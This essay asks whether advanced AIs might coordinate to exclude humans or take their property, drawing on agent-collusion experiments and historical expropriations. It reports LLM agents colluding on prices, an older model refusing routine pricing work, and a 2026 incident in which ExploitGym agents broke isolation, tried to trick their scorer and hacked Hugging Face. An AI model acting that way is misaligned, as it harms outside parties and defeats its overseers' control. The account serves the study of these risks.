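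Fish and colleagues also had GPT-4 agents bid in auctions on behalf of users. Two agents competed for an item that was worth the same to both users, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. Perfectly competitive bidders would each offer the full value and make no profit. Over 12 runs with instructions that pointed out the advantage of low bids, the agents made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. With instructions that pointed out that high bids win more auctions, they made 0.6%.

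In this auction, the agents cooperated by bidding low, which helped the human users they represented and hurt the seller.

Training can give a model some regard for people it isn't working for. In an early test of how well different models set prices for a single seller, Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of three runs. In one refusal, it said its advice might help the seller take advantage of consumers. Refusing was a clumsy way to protect them, since the task was routine pricing. The result is also several model generations old.

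*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found similar behaviour in agents that chose how much of several products to sell. The agents divided the markets between them. Fish and colleagues report that a 2025 follow-up also found high prices, to varying degrees, among models from Anthropic and Google. Much of this evidence, including the test of GPT-5.2, comes from the same research group, so an independent replication with recent models would be valuable.

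These experiments support part of the case that AIs would exclude humans. They show that AIs can settle on an outcome that harms third parties without negotiating, inspecting each other or being told to cooperate. The experiments also fit the argument that people can be harmed without any agreement among AIs, since each agent was only doing its job. But firms that overcharge their customers still need those customers to have money and be able to spend it, and the extra profit goes to the firms' owners, who for now are humans. Sellers that raised prices together would have much less reason to cooperate in removing their customers' legal rights.

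### Whether models favour text written by models

If AI agents chose suppliers and preferred those that sounded like AI, humans could lose business even when they offered something just as good. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis et al., 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) adapted a method from research on job discrimination to test for such a preference. Models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models chose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a human and the other by a language model. They tended to choose the option that a model had described.

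The models might simply have been choosing the better description. Comparing their choices with human judges' choices helps to test this. If humans like the same descriptions just as much, the models' preference may have little to do with AI. Laurito and colleagues discuss the human judges and the choice of datasets in their reply to a published critique by Yu.

Studies differ on whether models prefer AI writing in general or mainly their own. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could recognise text they had written and rated it more highly. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compares results from *AI-AI Bias* by which model wrote each description and which model chose, and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

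Whether models favour their own writing or AI writing in general matters for whether the line between AIs and humans could become a focal point. If each model favoured its own writing, AIs from different developers would be biased against each other as well as against humans. A shared preference for AI writing would put human writers at a disadvantage with all of them.

But a human can ask a model to write a product description and benefit from the same preference. People who couldn't afford a good model or didn't want to use one would be most at risk. A stronger test of bias against humans would keep the text the same and change only whether the model believed the seller was a human or an AI. Even a clear bias in that test would mainly be evidence that AIs might bypass humans in trade, and would be little evidence that they would take human property or stop courts from hearing human claims.

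### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw, and OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

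ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agent that set up the main message board had one of the impossible exercises and began by asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to each other, and they were soon working on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them.

The agents quickly organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. They developed rules for claiming control of shared work and for objecting to each other's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

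These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

Some agents also ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail but might give the group useful information about the scorer. The organisers looked for agents that had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, and sometimes pressured them to volunteer. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it judged that its own chances were already close to zero.

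METR noticed no agents free-riding on others' work and found few explicit exchanges of favours. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, several models often refused to contribute even in the first round of a repeated shared-resource game. *CoopEval* instructed each agent to maximise its own points, whereas the agents at OpenAI had nearly the same problem to solve as each other and were mostly copies of one model.

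### Why the agents attacked, and how closely related they were

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. It examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were trying to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 to help other agents. Many had more than one goal.

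These counts are approximate. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models it identified in the incident, for much of the analysis. METR caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

The attack was also based on a misunderstanding. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of setting up the board, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. They harmed an outside company while trying to pass a test, and METR does not report that they aimed to take power from humans.

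The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Ethical concerns also stopped an attempt to get data by emailing its owner. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their efforts to hide what they had done were mostly aimed at the scorer.

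About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and about 5% were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to the research model and notes that the agents were running with reduced safeguards. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training had encouraged agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain much of the agents' behavior, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether it does.

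Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The similarity between the agents may have helped keep it secret, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice about whether to report a plot.

The incident supports Yudkowsky's expectation that AIs could coordinate quickly and leave humans out. The agents coordinated through ordinary written messages, without needing to inspect each other's code. As the hen example would predict, they also kept working together when they attacked an outsider. But copies with a common aim have little reason to fear becoming the next victims, so this is weak evidence about AIs that own separate property.

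It is also a warning for Hanson's view, because the agents developed rules to manage their own work while ignoring the law that protected Hugging Face. However, they had no property, contracts or income that depended on that law, and Guive, Salib and Goldstein would all expect AIs in that position to have little reason to respect it. The agents that were easiest to recruit for sacrifices thought they had nothing left to lose, which fits this reasoning, although what they stood to lose was a test result.

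The case does not show that systems from rival developers would cooperate in the same way. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones that do this. But agents from different companies would be less likely to share a task or have the same training, and they might understand each other less easily. The agents at OpenAI often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context, which METR suggests may be because they were the same or similar AIs doing similar work. An experiment with agents from several developers, each acting for a client with conflicting interests, would resemble a non-local takeoff much more closely than this case does.

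## Whether taking human property would endanger property among AI systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face owned nothing, so they could not lose property by setting a precedent for seizing it. AIs that own property would have to weigh what they could take from humans against what they might lose afterwards. According to the precedent argument, they would leave human property alone, but how convincing this is depends heavily on how much humans own.

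### How much AIs would gain

Let $h$ be the share of all wealth that humans hold. If AIs took all of it and divided it in proportion to what each already owned, every AI's wealth would grow by

$$\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

That is about 1% when humans hold 1% of all wealth, 25% when they hold a fifth, and 150% when they hold 60%.

Against this gain, the precedent argument sets two costs. Let $q$ be the added chance that other AIs later rob an AI of everything, and $w$ the fraction of its wealth that it loses through weaker investment. On average, the AI gains if

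$$\frac{(1-q)(1-w)}{1-h}>1.$$

When $q$ and $w$ are small, this means roughly that $q+w$ must be less than $h$. If $q$ is 0.5% and $w$ is 0.6%, the AI would lose slightly by robbing humans who held 1% of all wealth. If humans held 60%, robbing them would leave the same AI with almost two and a half times its original wealth. The two costs together would have to destroy more than 60% of the AI's wealth to deter it.

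These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured $q$ or $w$ for AIs and the formula leaves out losses from fighting. Still, the formula suggests that concern about precedent would protect small human holdings much better than large ones.

Humans start with nearly all the wealth, so their share would have to pass through the dangerous range before it became small. If AI wealth doubled every year while human wealth stayed the same, $h$ would fall from 60% to 1% in about seven years. Humans would need some other protection for most of that time, such as the ability to fight back.

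Even small human holdings are safe only if taking them would make AIs fear for their own property almost as much as a large seizure would. If AIs expected any seizure to lead to losses worth half of what they took, taking human property would be profitable at every value of $h$. Some of the fear must therefore come from seeing AIs violate property rights at all, however little they take.

An AI that joins late has even less reason to hold back. If enough others have already decided to take human property, refusing won't stop the precedent from being set. The AI would face the same risk from that precedent and give up its share of the property. Fear of what might follow therefore won't deter AIs that are sure the taking will happen, though it can deter those that could still stop it.

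AIs could also take human property slowly to avoid setting an alarming precedent. If a tax exceeded the returns on human property by 2% of the property's value each year, it would halve that value in about 34 years. Owners already live with taxes, so many AIs might not see this one as a threat to their own property, especially if they helped decide who paid it.

The formula also helps explain why other Americans don't take everything in Alaska. American households own more than $150 trillion, so taking Alaska's $1 trillion would make the others less than 1% richer. In the AXRP interview, Filan added that Alaskans own guns and would resist somewhat, and that he and an Alaskan are in much the same position. All three facts make Alaskans safer than humans would be while they still owned most of the world but could no longer defend it.

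### Why an AI might expect to be next

The size of $q$ depends on whether AIs expect to become vulnerable themselves. Guive's main reason for thinking they would is that newer AIs will make older ones obsolete. He suggested to Filan that this could continue even after technology stopped improving, because fashions change. The AIs that are best at making one children's toy may be useless when children want a different one.

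He also argued that strong AIs might gain little by robbing weak ones. If an economy always needs small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, strong AIs that destroyed the existing ones would have to build more. But this weakens the protection for humans, because small models that know nobody has a reason to rob them don't need to defend humans in order to protect themselves.

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) studies a similar problem between rulers and citizens. It treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem, in which a ruler respects limits only if doing so serves the ruler's interest. The ruler can often rob one group while another does nothing to stop it.

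In an invented example, groups A and B each have 10, and a ruler tries to take 4 from A. The ruler fails only if both groups resist, and each group that resists loses 1. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's.

| | B stays out | B resists |
|---|---:|---:|
| A gives in | 6, 10 | 6, 9 |
| A resists | 5, 10 | 9, 9 |

B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A therefore expects no help and gives in, and the ruler takes the 4.

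The groups may do better if the ruler can try again. Suppose they agree to defend each other, and that if B ever fails to help, the agreement ends and the ruler robs one group in every later round. Let $t$ be the chance that the ruler picks B each time, and let $\delta$ be the discount factor, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. B should help A if

$$1<\frac{4t\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

At $\delta=0.9$, B should help if $t$ is above about 3%. If the ruler offered B half of what it took from A, B would give up 3 by helping instead of 1, so it should help only if $t$ is above about 8%. Even a fairly small risk of being next can therefore give a patient group reason to defend its neighbour. B has no reason to help if it is certain that the ruler will only ever rob A.

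Groups that expect no help from each other can also keep submitting, since neither gains by resisting alone. To resist together, they need to agree on what counts as an attack and trust each other to respond. Weingast argues that differences between groups make this hard without some way of organising it, and applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688.

In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the charters of towns that supported his Whig opponents, and the rival Tories largely went along with it. His brother James II then removed many Tories from office, and they learned that a king could turn on them as well. Leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a king must not do, so both parties could tell when to resist.

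The same settlement did little to protect Catholics in Ireland. The historian J. G. Simms estimated that their share of Irish land fell from 22% in 1688 to 14% in 1703, and a 1704 law barred them from buying more. Protestant landowners kept their estates for well over a century. They could protect one another's property while taking land from Catholics because everyone knew which rules applied to which group.

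Humans without power would be in a worse position than group A. B helps A partly because A will help B later, and powerless humans could not offer help in return. To protect human property, AIs would therefore have to punish each other for ignoring a robbery of humans.

Having several governments might also help protect human property. Weingast argues in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that federalism was critical to protecting markets in England and the United States. If owners can move their wealth, a government that confiscates property may lose business to its neighbours. Humans could spread their savings across places run by different AIs. But they couldn't move land, and spreading their savings wouldn't protect them if every government adopted the same rule against human owners.

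Guive argues that rules about property don't depend on human instincts. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described how hunter-gatherers use ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder to make skilled hunters share their kills. If people lived like this for most of their history, modern property cannot be an instinct, and AIs without human instincts might keep it too. But these hunter-gatherers also kept a stable order while taking from some of their own members.

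### Whether humans are an obvious group to rob

Grace worries about a clear division between AIs and humans partly because it would help AIs guess whose side other AIs would take. The division would also make an attack on humans less alarming to AIs afterwards. If no other division is as obvious, AIs can see robbing humans as a special case and expect the robbery to stop there, which lowers $q$ in the formula.

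She therefore thinks it would be terrible to give AIs and humans different laws, or separate legal systems like those of foreign nations. She would prefer a wide range of AIs, including mixtures of human and machine, and many small friendships and trading relationships between humans and AIs. These would make it harder to predict who would side with whom.

Participants in an online forum disagreed about how natural the line between humans and AI systems is. One argued that lawyers and accountants could use their expertise in contracts to write one that gave them all their clients' money, but they settle for high fees because that is much safer and easier to organise. Another replied that this would be less reassuring if lawyers were cleverer than everyone else, outnumbered them by millions and controlled the army. The first participant answered that lawyers also don't plan to rob green-eyed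 people born in January whose names begin with A.

The reply was that nobody would think of that group, whereas the division between AIs and humans is fairly natural, especially if the two have different values and humans cannot respond. This seems right, because every AI could tell which side it and the other AIs were on. The example of the lawyers is better evidence that specialists may prefer overcharging people to robbing them, but clients can also vote, go to court or hire other lawyers.

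Guive agrees that the line could matter, but points out that most natural divisions between people never lead to war. He also thinks current models don't have an especially alien culture. He warns that denying AIs rights would make the line more important, and gives the example of Haiti, where formerly enslaved people won independence and their ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, in 1804 ordered the killing of the remaining French.

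Haiti's 1805 constitution barred white people from owning land but made exceptions for some who had become Haitian, including Germans and Poles. Some of the Poles had come with the French army and changed sides. A new ruling group can therefore bar a clearly defined group from owning property and still exempt members who have joined the new rulers, though the exceptions in Haiti did not help most white people.

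The boundary of the group whose property is taken can also shift. Guive gives the example of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians with Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. An AI might similarly worry about who would define "human", since a rule against humans could later cover AIs made from scanned human brains.

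Companies with both human and AI owners would make human property harder to separate from AI property, as would loans and leases between humans and AIs. If an AI bank had lent a human money against a house and other AIs took the house, the bank would lose its security for the loan. But owning shares in the same company wouldn't necessarily protect humans, since a company can look up who owns each share. During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned shares in American companies, while American owners kept their property. The seizures included the American branch of the drug company Bayer, which the government sold at auction. Such ties are therefore likely to help most where taking human property would directly cost particular AIs money.

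### What happened to people who took property

Past expropriations are evidence about whether groups that take others' property usually make their own less secure. The cases below are not a representative sample, because people remember expropriations but rarely record the cases in which a minority kept its property. They can still show whether such groups ever kept property secure among themselves.

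| Case | Did the victims share a legal system with the takers? | Did the takers later lose security? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1918–21 | Yes, until the new rulers replaced it | Yes, as the economy collapsed |
| Uganda, 1972 | Yes | Yes, under the same government |
| British India, 1848–58 | Partly, through treaties and courts | Yes, when victims joined a revolt |
| Cherokee removal, 1830s | Partly, through treaties | Not among themselves |
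| Tasmania, 1820s–30s | In theory | Not after the war ended |
| Partition of Africa, from the 1880s | No | Germany did, in a later war |
| English monasteries, 1536–40 | Yes | No |
| Japanese Americans, 1942 | Yes | No |

Russia is Guive's main example of what happens when property becomes insecure. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. The economic historian Alec Nove gives a similar fall in output for large-scale industry, 79% between 1913 and 1921, but a smaller fall of 69% for industry as a whole. Lenin brought back private trade in 1921.

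If robbing humans caused a loss this large, AIs would not profit from it even when humans held 60% of all wealth. But Russia had also been through a world war and a civil war. More importantly, the Bolsheviks attacked property in general and took grain from people whose work they needed. AIs that took only from humans who no longer worked would give producers much less reason to stop producing.

Uganda is a closer comparison, because the government singled out a minority. In August 1972 Idi Amin gave most of the country's Asians 90 days to leave. They were about 1% of the population but received roughly a fifth of national income. If they also held about a fifth of the country's wealth, everyone else could have become 25% richer by taking it, assuming the businesses kept running as before.

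Uganda's government handed thousands of Asian-owned firms and farms to new owners, many of them soldiers and officials with little experience of running them. By widely quoted figures, the economy shrank by about 5% over the next three years, and manufacturing output fell by about two-thirds by 1979. The government then seized British-owned companies, and African Ugandans had little protection from its soldiers. A later government returned many properties to their Asian owners.

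This fits the precedent argument, but other causes are hard to separate. Amin had taken power in a coup and was already killing opponents, so the expulsion may have been as much a symptom of lawlessness as a cause of it. Uganda also lost the skills of the people it expelled, which would not be a problem for an AI economy that no longer used human labour.

### Conquest and settlement

Guive thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors usually take. He notes that neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors seized everything, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948.

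The British also learned that taking more could be dangerous. From 1848 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several Indian states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, refusing to recognise heirs they had adopted. In 1856 he annexed Awadh, where large landholders then lost many of their villages. Some of those who lost out joined the revolt of 1857. The historian Thomas Metcalf describes how the British afterwards promised to respect the remaining princes' rights and restored much of the Awadh landholders' position. The East India Company, which had carried out the annexations, lost the government of India to the Crown.

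The danger in India came from people who could still fight. Guive similarly says that weak groups in insurgencies often do great damage even when they lose. In the interview, Filan noted that the more valuable AIs' property became, the more humans could destroy, though AIs might also become much better at guarding it. The damage humans could do gives AIs a reason for restraint that does not depend on their fear of each other.

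In the United States, settlers took land from Native nations and kept secure titles among themselves. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court considered land that speculators had bought from the Piankeshaw and Illinois nations before independence. The court ruled for William M'Intosh, who had bought his land from the United States government. It held that Native nations had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government.

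The ruling gave Native people a weaker kind of property. It made settlers' property safer by requiring all their titles to come from a recognised government. The legal historian Stuart Banner has shown that settlers often bought Native land, though frequently through fraud or under pressure. Settlers could therefore respect the form of a contract while controlling the terms on which Native people had to sell.

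The Cherokees had done much that a weaker group might hope would protect it. They had signed treaties with the United States, set up commercial farms and, in 1827, adopted a written constitution. Georgia claimed authority over their territory and barred them from testifying against white people in its courts. In 1831 the Supreme Court held that the Cherokee Nation could not bring a case before it as a foreign state. A year later, it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the federal government did not stop Georgia from taking the land. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees to move west, and thousands died.

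Guive argues that Indian removal was a mistake even for those who took the land. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native people to adopt more intensive farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without suffering. Guive thinks this policy was working for the Cherokees until Andrew Jackson abandoned it. Other nations then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars longer and more expensive.

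Those wars cost Americans a great deal, but they were fought against the people whose land Americans were taking. Settlers did not begin to treat each other's farms as land they could seize. Georgia gave out much of the Cherokee land by lottery in 1832. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie traced men who had taken part and found that the winners were still considerably richer on average in 1850. Their gains had lasted 18 years in a society whose whole land system depended on earlier seizures.

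Longer-run history is also hard to reconcile with the idea that taking from outsiders undermines everyone's property. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) uses a measure of how well countries protect investors from expropriation. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all scored near the top for 1985 to 1995. In all four, settlers had taken land from the people who lived there first.

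Guive considers Tasmania the case where taking property was most clearly rational for the takers. British settlers and soldiers killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians in the 1820s, and the government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island in the 1830s. British law treated Aboriginal people as subjects of the Crown, but the governor declared martial law against them in 1828. Settlers then held the land under British titles.

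Guive says that the British had nobody to negotiate with and that the Tasmanians gradually died out. Both claims are misleading. George Augustus Robinson, who worked for the colonial government, persuaded many survivors to leave, and the historian Henry Reynolds argues that they believed they had agreed terms with him. Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania. The British took the Tasmanians' land even though they could talk to them.

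Guive also observes that conquerors tend to take more when the gap between the two societies is wider. He uses this to explain why Indian princes kept so much and Tasmanians kept so little. If the pattern held for AIs, a small gap would be fairly reassuring, but AIs far beyond human ability would probably take nearly everything. He guesses that the danger is greatest if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society, and smaller if many kinds of AIs gradually join human organisations.

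Conquerors can also cooperate without forming one society. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, none of them African, agreed on rules for recognising each other's claims to the African coast. European governments then drew many of Africa's borders in treaties with each other. They remained rivals and nearly fought over Sudan in 1898, but they avoided war with one another over African land for thirty years.

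The colonial powers went to war with each other in 1914, and Germany lost all its colonies to the Allies. But the war began over the Balkans, so it is weak evidence that dividing Africa had made the colonial powers less secure. African rulers who had hoped that the balance of power between Europeans would protect their territory would mostly have been disappointed long before then.

### Taking property under a shared law

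Conquest easily fits the view that AIs would exclude humans, because conquerors and their victims usually began with separate institutions. Hanson and Guive hope that AIs and humans would already share institutions. The seizure of England's monasteries is a harder test of that hope, because the monasteries had held land under English law for centuries and owned perhaps a quarter of the land in England.

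Henry VIII and Parliament closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540. The Crown took their property and soon sold much of it to landowners and merchants, while many former monks received pensions. In 1547 Parliament also closed the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. The seizures had spread to similar religious property, but not to the buyers' estates. Even Mary I, who restored Catholicism in the 1550s, had to let the buyers keep the land.

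The economy did not collapse either. In a 2021 study of the dissolution's long-run effects, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that places with more former monastic land later had more industry and more productive farming, which they attribute partly to the land becoming easier to buy and sell. This is close to the outcome that should most worry someone relying on the precedent argument, because the state took a large share of the country's property from owners it could easily identify, gave many of them a modest income, and left everyone else's property secure.

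In 1536, a large uprising in northern England, the Pilgrimage of Grace, demanded among other things that the king restore the monasteries. He defeated it, and distributing the monasteries' land gave many powerful families a reason to oppose any later attempt to return it. AIs that divided human property among themselves would have the same reason to oppose returning it.

A democracy with strong courts can also take property from a minority without frightening the majority. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, about two-thirds of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast. Many had only days to sell their farms and businesses, often for a fraction of their value. Other Americans did not respond by investing less, and their property remained safe.

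The government later paid about $37 million for lost property under a 1948 law, and in 1988 Congress apologised and granted each survivor $20,000. Japanese Americans had campaigned for this redress for years, and by then some were members of Congress. Humans robbed by AIs could hope for the same redress only if they could still vote, sue or find allies among the AIs.
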